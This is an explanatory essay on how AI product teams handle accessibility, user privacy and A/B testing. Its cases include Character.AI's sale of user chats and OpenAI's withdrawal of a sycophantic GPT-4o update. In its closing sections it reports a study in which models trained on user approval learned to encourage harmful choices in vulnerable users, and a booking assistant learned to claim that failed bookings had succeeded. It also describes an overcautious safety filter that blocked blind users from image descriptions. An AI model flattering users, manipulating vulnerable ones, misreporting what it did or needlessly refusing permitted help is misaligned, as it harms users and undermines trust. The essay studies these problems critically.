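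The company reviewed products for accessibility and for responsible AI separately. Its accessibility guidelines were detailed but written for traditional screens and apps, while its responsible-AI guidelines were broader, changed often and needed interpretation. A missing caption was clearly an accessibility issue, and a stereotyped image seemed to be a responsible-AI issue, but responsible-AI reviewers mainly looked at race, gender and sometimes age or nationality. One team had tested a system for detecting people in images across skin tones, genders and ages. When an analyst asked whether it had also tested for bodily differences, the team seemed confused. Another analyst admitted that her team had not told product groups to make sure their launches worked with a screen reader. She flagged accessibility problems when they looked "extra bad" to her.

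Sometimes the two sets of rules conflicted outright. A team wanted blind and low-vision users to be able to ask questions about images, but responsible-AI policy required a safety filter that blocked material such as pornography. The analyst reviewing the feature thought the company should go against its policy, because the filter denied blind users content that sighted users could already see. That seems right for a picture that the user already has and may lawfully see. Describing it only conveys what a sighted person could see, whereas a request for new sexual material asks the model to create something. A filter that treats the two alike takes access away only from people who rely on descriptions. There could still be a case for blocking descriptions of illegal images, but that rule would be narrower than the one the team had to follow.

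Even when people agreed that something was wrong, they argued about who should fix it. A UX manager described a problem passing between hardware and software teams "like a hot potato". Generative AI adds another possible owner, since one team may build the model, another may build the application, and a third party may publish the result. The company had also lost experts through layoffs and reorganisations. A product manager who had worked there for more than ten years could point to templates and tools for accessibility, but could no longer name a direct contact.

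Volunteers filled some of the gaps. Employees from different backgrounds joined an informal programme to look for harmful model behaviour, and an affinity group for disabled staff collected feedback and lobbied for accessibility goals. The UX manager did unassigned accessibility work for about six months, until the company created a role for it. She thought this happened because people had got tired of hearing about the issue. Until then, disabled users' access had depended on one employee's persistence.

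### Someone else's job

*I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) found a similar division of labour in interviews with 16 people in the United States who built human-like AI, including chatbots, robots and digital avatars. Twelve had not considered the needs of neurodivergent users, such as people with autism or ADHD, whose ways of thinking and communicating differ from what most people expect. One participant had made a chatbot easier for colour-blind people to read but said of neurodivergent users that "it's not something I consider". The same person explained the team's outlook: "We weren't UI people; we were ML people." Another participant thought accessibility was the product team's responsibility. A third doubted that a model for doctors and biologists needed to be accessible, although some people in those professions have disabilities.

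It is reasonable to leave button labels to a product team, but much less reasonable to leave it to deal with the consequences of training, because a team that receives a finished model can do little about speech the model never learned to understand. This problem also affects users who are not disabled but fall outside the typical case. One participant reported that bots had trouble recognising Indian names, which frustrated the people who had them.

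Some participants also assumed that the typical user would prefer a friendly system. One wanted a system to be "cute, perky, and friendly", and two had given theirs a prominent face. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025), a dissertation that includes the same interviews, cites earlier research in which autistic people preferred less human-like robots and chatbots. Other studies found that human-like ones could make other users more satisfied. If both findings hold, no single manner suits everyone, and a setting that lets users choose would serve them better than a designer's guess. Some participants did guess at what users needed. One suggested "extra persuasive intervention tools" for neurodivergent people, who supposedly lacked motivation, without having studied their needs.

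Eleven of the 16 interviewees had doctorates and some were building research projects, so the findings may apply less to commercial products. But the most common barrier to accessibility, named by six interviewees, was their organisation's priorities, which better training for machine-learning engineers would not change.

### What AI has made easier

Disabled people also have strong reasons to want these products. Moharana and colleagues review research on AI that describes images, captions speech, helps people with dyslexia write and lets people with severe motor impairments communicate faster. Before such tools, a blind person who came across an image without a description online usually had to ask someone to describe it or do without. Now they can ask AI for a description and then ask questions about it. In February 2026, a member of the W3C task force working on the AI paper said that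 AI image descriptions used to be vague but were becoming more detailed.

A detailed description can still be wrong. In April the same task force discussed telling users to combine "critical acceptance" with vigilance, and its chair warned that "The mistakes will not be obvious", according to the W3C minutes. Vigilance is harder for blind users, who can't check a description by looking at the picture as a sighted person can. They can ask again or try another model, but both answers may contain the same error, and asking a sighted friend brings back the dependence that the tool was supposed to remove.

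Captions raise a similar problem for deaf users. If someone speaks 150 words a minute and the software gets 95% of them right, it makes seven or eight mistakes a minute. A garbled word is easy to notice and often easy to guess, but "fifteen" in place of "fifty" is hard to notice or correct, and could be dangerous in a conversation about medicine. Both mistakes lower the overall accuracy rate by the same amount. To find out whether its captions were good enough, a team would have to count the errors that changed the meaning and ask deaf users how many of those they had noticed.

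These tools let disabled people do much that they previously couldn't, and withholding them until they never make mistakes would be overcautious, since sighted and hearing people use fallible assistants too. But higher standards are justified because a disabled user may have no other way to check an answer. The product should therefore make its uncertainty plain and offer a way to reach a human when the answer matters.

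### How an average hides a small group

A product team can miss all of these problems and still have excellent overall figures. Suppose 1,000 people each make one request to a voice assistant, and 20 of them have a speech disability. The team compares its old version with a new one.

| Requests understood | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 980 other users | 882 (90%) | 931 (95%) |
| 20 users with a speech disability | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) |
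| All 1,000 users | 894 (89.4%) | 937 (93.7%) |

The average rises by more than four percentage points while the assistant becomes half as useful to the smaller group. An A/B test that compared only the totals would favour the new version. If the 20 people then stopped using it, the average would rise again, to 95%.

Small trials are not much better at finding the problem. One UX manager interviewed by Moharana and colleagues said their team aimed for 10% of participants to be disabled, or two people in a study of 20. If a fault affects three in ten disabled users, the chance that it affects neither of two chosen at random is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Even that figure assumes the fault is spread across disabilities, and two participants who use wheelchairs will not reveal a problem with a screen reader. W3C's proposed assertion about training data has the same weakness, because it calls for disability-related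 information in proportion to the general population, which may mean very few examples of a rare disability.

The obvious remedy is to recruit disabled people for studies at a higher rate than their share of the population, report results for each group and set a minimum standard that the product must meet for every group. A UX researcher at the company worried that this would overburden small communities with requests to take part. It might, but paying people properly and asking them about decisions that are still open would make the burden easier to justify.

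Inclusive design goes further by designing from the start for people whom the usual product would exclude. It often gives users several ways to do the same thing, such as speaking, typing or pointing. Its advocates often cite kerb ramps, which cities built for wheelchair users and which also help people with prams and suitcases. The research manager in the study by Moharana and colleagues found that this "curb cut" effect appealed to executives, who liked that an accessible feature could have many other users. The argument is good when it is true, but it doesn't help people whose needs nobody else shares. Better recognition of sign language would be worth building even though it would mostly benefit people who sign.

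To report results by group, a team also has to know who belongs to each group. The data scientist with the unintelligible recordings did not know whose voices they were, and the speakers may not have wanted the company to know they had a disability.

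## Can a team study its users closely and still protect their privacy?

Any team that tries to learn from its users faces the same conflict as the data scientist with the recordings. It needs to know what people do and where the product fails them, but it could also leak, sell or misuse what it learns.

Chatbots make the conflict worse because people tell them private things. Suppose a woman tells her assistant at one in the morning that she has stopped taking her antidepressants because she can't afford the prescription, and that her husband doesn't know. A click log would show only that she opened the app at 1:04 and stayed for 11 minutes. The chat record covers her health, her finances and a secret in her marriage. A researcher who read it might discover that the assistant had failed to warn her about stopping the drug suddenly, but the company could also use it for other purposes. According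 to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), long, candid conversations are the kind of material companies use to train chatbots to sound more human and keep people engaged.

### Where the message goes

With most chatbots, a user's message travels to the company's servers and is stored with the user's account. Software may then check it for signs of danger. These checks can get people help, but they also create new records. Character.AI, a companion app that filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, gave risk scores to users it had flagged. The scores were among the data it later put up for sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

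People may also read users' messages. In 2025 Google told users of its Gemini chatbot that human reviewers saw some conversations. Google could keep those conversations for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deleted the originals. Detaching them gives limited protection when the text itself identifies someone. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst quoted in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), said that intimate details can identify people even after a company removes their names.

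The assistant may also save a note for later use that she has stopped her medication. When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in 2024, it stored such notes separately from conversations, so deleting a conversation did not delete the notes taken from it. Memory would let a dot ask her next week how she is doing, but it could also make the word "antidepressants" appear on a phone screen in front of her husband.

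A setting often determines whether the message helps train a future model. In August 2025 Anthropic asked people on its consumer plans whether they would allow training on their chats. It would keep new chats for up to five years if they agreed, and apply its existing 30-day retention period if they didn't. A company can leave a deleted chat out of future training, but it can't easily remove the chat's influence from a model it has already trained. Some settings also make users give up a feature if they refuse. Gemini users once had to give up their chat history to opt out of training, but by November 2026 they no longer did, according to TechSpot.

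Companies can also use conversations for advertising. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI in most countries to choose the posts and ads they saw. It said it would not use certain topics for ads, including health, religion and political views. That would cover the antidepressants, but Meta did not list money trouble, and a lender might pay well to reach someone who can't afford a prescription.

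Deleting a chat does not guarantee that the company will erase it promptly. OpenAI usually removed deleted chats within 30 days, but for several months in 2025 a court order in a copyright case required it to keep many of them.

### What worried users in 2023

For Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo (2024), in *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI*, 13 volunteers recruited around universities in the American Midwest each chose a personal topic. They discussed it for 15 minutes with Meta's BlenderBot and 15 minutes with ChatGPT, and then gave an interview. This is earlier work, from the spring of 2023, when few people had much experience of such chatbots. The researchers identified nine privacy harms, six of them from a list that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006:

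- Monitoring, interrogation and behavioural manipulation concern the conversation itself. Users felt that the chatbot was watching, questioning or steering them.
- Aggregation, linkability and identification concern what a company could work out by combining details, connecting them or matching them to a real person.
- Disclosure, insecurity and secondary use concern what happens afterwards, when a company shares the data, fails to protect it or uses it for something else.

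One man asked BlenderBot to help him request a raise. The chatbot replied "Ur secret remains safe wid me" and asked for an email address and password for his boss's mailbox. He later said that he had felt watched and even worried that the chatbot would call his boss. Another participant got an example about seafood that had nothing to do with them. If it had been relevant, they said, "I would probably be freaking out", although a team trying to personalise its product would have counted a relevant example as a success.

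The interviews record what people feared, and Gumusel and colleagues did not establish that anyone had misused the participants' data. But fear affects the help people get. One participant who asked for advice about dealing with their aunts held back the full family situation because they didn't want the AI to have it. The woman with the prescription might likewise leave out the fact that matters most for her safety.

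### From a product idea to a list of risks

Product teams often consider privacy late. *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to help people who are not privacy experts assess an AI product while it is still an idea. Eleven practitioners from eight companies first tried a prototype, each on a consumer AI product they had worked on. One had thought about privacy risks only as a matter of legal compliance. Another, who disliked assuming that users would do anything bad, was on a team that had ignored privacy until the end of a project and then spent two more weeks working with other engineers to fix the problems. The practitioners wanted to see which feature caused each risk and to get help deciding which risks to deal with first.

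The finished tool, Privy, takes them through five steps:

1. Describe the product, its purpose and the data it needs.
2. List intended and unintended uses, with the people who would benefit from each or exploit it.
3. Work out what the AI must be able to do for those uses, and what data that requires.
4. Choose the most important of 12 types of privacy risk, describe how each could arise and whom it would affect, and rank them.
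5. Propose ways to reduce each risk, and put everything into a report for the rest of the team.

For the cheerful check-in message, the team might consider in the second step a controlling partner who reads the user's notifications. In the third, it would find that a personal check-in requires the assistant to remember what the user last confided. In the fourth, it could describe the risk as exposure, one of Privy's 12 types. It might then decide to hide the message's content on a locked phone and never let the assistant be the first to mention a health problem.

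Lee and colleagues made two versions of Privy, a worksheet and a tool that uses a language model to suggest uses and risks. At the last step, the AI version gives users questions instead of ready-made solutions, so that they have to think for themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 24 other practitioners to one version or the other. Each practitioner assessed one of two imaginary products, a meeting assistant or a tool for choosing who sees a social media post, and described three risks. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version each practitioner had used. On their six-point scale, 3 meant "slightly disagree" and 4 meant "slightly agree".

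| Experts' average agreement that… | Worksheet | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| the risk is relevant to the product | 4.06 | 5.09 |
| the risk could have a significant impact | 4.49 | 5.46 |
| the plan deals with the risk | 3.35 | 4.37 |
| the plan is practical | 3.42 | 4.42 |

With either version, practitioners were better at finding risks than at reducing them. They thought their plans were effective for 78% of the risks, but experts rated the plans lower. The AI version did better on every measure, but its users could copy the model's risk descriptions unchanged, so the results partly reflect the model's output rather than the users' own skill. That is fine if the company only wants a better report, but it is a concern if the company wants staff who can spot the next problem themselves, and some participants feared that others would simply accept the suggestions. Everyone in the experiment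 used a version of Privy, so the results don't show how well they would have done without it.

Ten of the 24 participants saw more risks or fewer benefits in the product after using Privy. Several doubted that this would change much at work. One said it was "ultimately up to leadership" whether to act on a risk or release the feature anyway. Another thought developers would keep such reports from their bosses, because a report that lists a risk also shows that somebody missed it. Ahlawat and colleagues found a similar gap between adding ethics procedures and changing products. Privy can give an advocate better arguments, but employees will report fewer problems if their company punishes them for finding any.

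### Learning from groups instead of individuals

A team needs to know how often people ask about stopping their medication and whether the answers they get are safe, but it seldom needs to know who asked. One way to learn this is to let staff see only summaries of large groups of conversations, as in Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, a model gives each group a title, and staff see only groups that include enough different users. For example, staff might learn that 3,200 people had asked about stopping antidepressants without seeing what any of them wrote.

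This limits what staff see, but a model still processes every conversation, and the company may still store the originals. A title can also reveal a private detail. Even totals can expose what someone asked about. If a report shows that 3,200 people had asked about a topic on Monday and 3,201 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that only one person joined in between can tell that this person asked about it.

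Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing statistics, deals with this by adding random noise to the totals. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. A method M of producing statistics meets the standard if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can affect what others see. If ε is 0.1, including her record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A smaller ε protects her better but requires more noise. With the usual method for a simple count, an ε of 0.1 produces an average error of about ten people. This hardly matters in a group of 3,200, but it makes a count of the 20 voice-assistant users with speech disabilities almost useless. A minimum group size would hide them altogether. Privacy protection can therefore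 hide the same people who disappear in an average, so a team that relies on it will still need to invite some of these people to take part in research.

Another approach is to run the model on the user's phone, so that her messages need not reach the company at all. The company may still learn when she opened the app, and anyone who can unlock the phone may be able to read the chat. The company also can't check the chat for bad advice unless she chooses to send it.

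A phone can run only a fairly small model, so harder requests may have to go to a sealed server. Apple introduced one such system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. The phone encrypts the request and sends it to a server that is designed to keep out even Apple's staff and that keeps nothing after replying. Apple publishes the server software so that outside experts can check it. The system still reveals that a phone sent a request, and roughly when. If an assistant on such a server searched the web for cheaper antidepressants, the search company would see the query. A dot is also harder to protect this way, because it works while its owner is asleep and has to remember something between conversations.

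### Character.AI's promises in bankruptcy

Technical limits matter most when a company stops keeping its promises or can no longer afford to. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A Justice Department filing reported by Smalley put the service's audience at 12 million people a month, who typically spent two hours a day on it.

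When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it said it would not share anything "unless you give the okay", according to the filing. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, recounts that testers from two consumer groups got much the same answer from a character posing as a therapist.

Character.AI's privacy policy told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, let the company disclose certain information in a sale of its assets. The company argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July,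 while trying to sell its assets.

In November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a one-day-old firm that offered $10 million. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the company later disclosed that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder. Rijo (2026) examined the signed contract in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent, and it did not commit the buyer to any privacy rules after the sale.

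The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The Illinois Attorney General said the proposed terms would let the buyer ignore requests to delete data and resell it. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject the terms. The genetic-testing company 23andMe, which went bankrupt in 2025, had at least told its customers more. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that every version of its privacy statement since 2007 had warned that a buyer might get their data and had said that the statement would still apply to the buyer.

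Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai said on 2 December that users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their characters and chat histories, but that under-18s' accounts and the data linked to them would not move. It also said that the buyer was committed to high privacy standards. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

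The company has a point about continuity, since deleting every chat would upset some users who had talked to a character for months. But someone who once told a "therapist" about self-harm and never came back gains nothing from the transfer. The company could ask each user whether to move or delete their data, and delete the data of anyone who did not answer. Leaving out under-18s is a real concession, though the exclusion may miss children who gave a false age when they signed up.

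The court also ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The ombudsman is closer to the independent user advocate that *A List Apart* wanted than anything the companies in Wong's interviews had. The company's management can't abolish the post, whereas management at Genevieve's company was able to take away the accessibility team's power. But the ombudsman can only advise the judge, and came in after the company had collected the data and run out of money. By then, TechSpot observed, user data was the main asset left for creditors. An advocate inside the company could have done more years earlier by getting it to delete old chats, which then could not have been sold.

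### How much a consent screen can justify

Companies usually answer privacy objections by pointing out that users agreed, and this answer has some merit. People differ in how much they are willing to share, and asking them respects those differences better than having a designer guess. If the woman with the prescription understands that her chats may help train a model and is happy with that, a user-focused team has no good reason to overrule her.

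The difficulty is that most agreements involve very little. Mildner and colleagues heard that not everyone reads the terms, but Saubestre's objection applies even to users who read them carefully. Users accept a privacy policy long before anyone is thinking about a sale, so she thought they should at least have to opt in when one comes up. Character.AI's chatbots had also told users that their chats were confidential. If a company's chatbot contradicts its privacy policy, clicking "I agree" is poor evidence that a user accepted the policy's version.

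Her consent also doesn't cover her husband, who is affected by the product but doesn't use it and never saw a consent screen. She is entitled to talk about her marriage to a chatbot, just as she is to a friend, but that doesn't give the company his permission to keep details about him for years or use them to choose advertisements.

A participant in the Privy study dismissed the tool's AI-generated suggestion to obtain consent, saying that "you wouldn't set out to design a product without consent" and then congratulate yourself for adding it. That seems right. Consent is a minimum for optional uses of data, such as training, and the team should ask for it separately, when the use becomes relevant, without taking features away from people who refuse. Consent is a weak justification for uses that people could not have foreseen, so the team has to set its own limits on those, such as deleting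 chats early and keeping health and money troubles out of advertising regardless of what the user agreed to.

How a team tests its consent screen shows what it wants the screen to do. An A/B test that selects the wording most users accept will favour whatever gets them to click, whether or not they understand it. The team could instead ask a sample of users the next day what they agreed to. If most of them can't say, the team should rewrite the screen and ask everyone for consent again.

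## Can usage data show what is good for users?

Besides consent screens, teams use A/B tests to compare versions of a chatbot's personality, what it remembers and how often it messages users first. Defenders of A/B testing are right in some respects that it is the most honest way to serve users, but a test can only pick the version that scores best on the metric the team chose, and that metric rarely measures how well users are doing.

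### From a metric to a launch

Suppose the designer and the revenue manager agree to settle their argument about the cheerful check-in message with an experiment. They would go through four steps:

1. Choose a metric. It has to be something the team can read from its logs, such as the share of users who open the app on a given day.
2. Split users at random. One group gets the message and the other doesn't. Because chance alone decides who gets it, the groups should be alike in other ways, including ways the team never recorded.
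3. Compare the groups. After a week or so, an analyst checks whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. The yardstick is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, and analysts usually take anything beyond two standard errors seriously.
4. Ship the winner. Everyone gets the version with the better number, and the next test starts from there.

Randomly assigning users to get a new feature or not is a much better way to measure its effect than watching a graph of usage over time. If people open the app more often in the week after a launch, the cause might be the start of the school term, but in a randomized test the start of term affects users with and without the feature equally.

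The method becomes powerful when a team repeats it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this with the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team collected conversations and filtered them for privacy and safety. Annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, and engineers used the rankings to build a reward signal. Other models predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or carry on chatting within ten minutes, which helped the team select training examples. The team then trained a new chat model and tested it on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight models released this way beat the baseline. The largest gains were 8.8% in the "breadth" of engagement and 19.4% in its "depth", Meta's two summary measures of how people used the characters.

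Even a week can be too slow for a team with many versions to compare. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, forecast the results of A/B tests on an AI assistant. They trained a classifier on old conversations to predict whether a user would come back for a new session within six hours. They had each new version of the assistant answer 4,832 stored prompts, scored the answers, and converted the scores into a predicted change in engagement. Across 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the forecasts never predicted a clear rise where the experiment found a clear fall, or the reverse. They recommend using the forecast to decide which versions to test first, but still rely on the experiment to decide whether to launch.

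Li and colleagues warn that a training label that fails to match engagement gives "a precise score for the wrong construct". The same warning applies to engagement if the team wants to know whether people are better off.

### The case for counting what people do

Builders often misjudge users, as the developers of the workplace agent did when their coaching feature made an employee feel watched. Experiments can correct these misjudgments by showing how users respond. They also include people who would never answer a survey or write to customer support, and they give a junior researcher evidence that a chief marketing officer can't dismiss as opinion. If a designer thinks check-in messages are intrusive, but nearly everyone reads them and hardly anyone turns them off, the designer should at least consider that the objection may reflect their own taste rather than users'.

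*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes an argument at OpenAI over whether usage mattered. In early 2023, Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, had the company start tracking how often people used the chatbot. He recalled that this was controversial because colleagues from research backgrounds asked why it mattered whether people used it. Turley had a point, since a laboratory that ignores whether anyone wants its product is judging the product by the laboratory's own standards.

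Users in an A/B test seldom know they are in one, which raises a question of consent. This seems acceptable for most changes, because the company could have given the new version to everyone without a test, which would have exposed more people to it and taught the company less. The objection is stronger when the team has reason to think one version could hurt someone. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it.

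Requiring consent is a good rule for researchers, but it has an odd result if companies apply it only to studies labeled as well-being research. A team could make a chatbot warmer for thousands of people without asking them if it recorded only whether they came back, but it would need their permission to study whether the same change made them lonelier. The risk comes from the change to the chatbot, so consent should depend on what the new version might do to people, whatever the team plans to measure.

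### A successful test of a harmful change

In a hypothetical test, a team gives 100,000 users a friendlier assistant while another 100,000 keep the old one. The new assistant is slightly better for 98% of its users, who each gain one unit of welfare. The other 2% are vulnerable, perhaps because they are isolated or unwell. They come to rely on the assistant, sleep less and neglect their friends, and each loses 60 units.

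| Users in each arm | Return daily, old version | Return daily, new version | Welfare change per person | Total welfare change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98,000 most users | 39,200 (40%) | 40,670 (41.5%) | +1 | +98,000 |
| 2,000 vulnerable users | 1,000 (50%) | 1,500 (75%) | −60 | −120,000 |
| All 100,000 | 40,200 (40.2%) | 42,170 (42.2%) | −0.22 | −22,000 |

The standard error of the difference in return rates is

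√(0.402 × 0.598 / 100,000 + 0.4217 × 0.5783 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0022,

or 0.22 percentage points. The observed rise is 1.97 points, about nine standard errors, so chance is not a serious explanation. The new assistant really does make people come back more often. It also makes them worse off on average, and nothing in the team's data would reveal this, because the last two columns of the table exist only in the example. Ten times as many users would give a more precise estimate of the return rate and no information about welfare.

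The harm even improves the result, because vulnerable people are 2% of users but account for 500 of the 1,970 extra daily visitors, about a quarter. Reporting results by group would not expose this harm. It would have exposed the voice assistant that stopped understanding people with speech disabilities, because their success rate fell. Here, a team that looked at the vulnerable users separately would find that their return rate had risen by 25 points, and might conclude that they loved the product more than anyone else did.

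The verdict also depends on how much welfare each vulnerable person loses. If each lost fewer than 49 units, the new assistant would raise average welfare. An analyst can't tell from the logs whether the loss is 40 units or 60, or whether there is a loss at all.

### What OpenAI missed in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o because it had done well in an A/B test, then withdrew it within days. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the launch.

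OpenAI trained each update to GPT-4o on several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and helpful, and its engineers decided how much each one counted. The April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said such a signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

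The new version then went through review, where it generally scored well on the company's standard tests and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests cover thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because engineers had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and the test partly measured whether that training had worked.

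OpenAI also has specialists talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, these specialists were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the launch process measured it. Managers therefore had to choose between good figures and a few experts' unease, and they went with the figures. The company later called this "the wrong call" and accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly.

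The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before its release. It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. The promise about blocking launches matters most, because it lets a specialist's judgement count against a metric. But the managers who made the wrong call, or their successors, still decide when to block a launch.

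### HH, GG and the goal of 5%

Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Their article adds details that OpenAI left out of its own account.

 

The version OpenAI released in April was called HH internally. Four employees said that people in the A/B test preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then the rate of return had become an important measure for the product team.

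The newspaper's account of the vibe check is also less favorable to the company. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. In that case, employees had correctly identified the problem, but the company had no procedure that required anyone to act on it.

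Users outside the test complained almost at once. When one asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. These complaints were also user feedback, and within a weekend they exposed what the test had missed. People could explain what was wrong in their own words and compare notes in public, giving details that a record of return visits to an app does not contain.

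The rollback did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a March version that was itself one of "the last couple of" updates Sam Altman had described as too sycophantic. In May 2025 a user named Allan Brooks spent weeks in conversations in which ChatGPT persuaded him that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts, more than a million words in all. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) recounts that Brooks contacted OpenAI's support staff to report severe psychological harm, who first told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and later suggested giving bad responses a thumbs-down. On any measure of engagement, Brooks would have looked like one of the product's most satisfied users.

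In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The company uses yellow, orange and red for rising levels of urgency, and Altman later moved to red, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows*. OpenAI was under real pressure, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed that ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

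### Does ChatGPT aim to hold attention?

Between the rollback and the Code Orange, OpenAI published a statement to users, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," the company wrote. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also said it tracked whether people came back each day, week or month, because returning was a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

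These statements are consistent, because a company can want frequent visits without wanting long ones. For example, someone may check a bus timetable for twenty seconds every morning. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which a company that only wanted longer sessions would have no reason to add.

The word "because" is the weak point, since people return to things that flatter them or that they find hard to give up, as well as to things that are useful. If the employees' account is right, HH is a counterexample, since people came back to it more often and the company withdrew it as a mistake. Good help can also make people return less often. If the woman who couldn't afford her antidepressants finds a cheaper pharmacy and tells her husband, she may have less need to talk to her assistant at one in the morning.

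The October goal doesn't prove bad faith, since daily active users can rise because new people join, without anyone forming a stronger habit. But Turley reportedly set the goal while complaining that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, which suggests he also had existing users in mind. OpenAI's claim is therefore believable about time spent but less so about habits. It would be easier to accept if the company published how often people did what they came for, and said whether it prioritizes that figure or the return rate when the two conflict.

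### When approval is the whole reward

In the April update, thumbs ratings were one reward signal among several. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model learns from user approval alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model on the well-rated and badly rated conversations.

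In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. Most gave better ratings to sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, gave better ratings to encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still advising everyone else properly. It learned this without being told to look for vulnerable users, because treating the two groups differently got better ratings than treating them alike. The researchers call this manipulation, though philosophers define that word in several ways.

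The usual checks missed it. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. Two attempted remedies were also disappointing:

- Mixing in safety training, up to three quarters of the data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests.
- Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked in some settings and backfired in others. A booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of their trips.

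Williams and colleagues ran a simulation rather than an experiment on real people, which would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Their models were small by current standards, and approval was the only reward. The results show that this incentive can produce targeting, but not that it has done so in any company's product.

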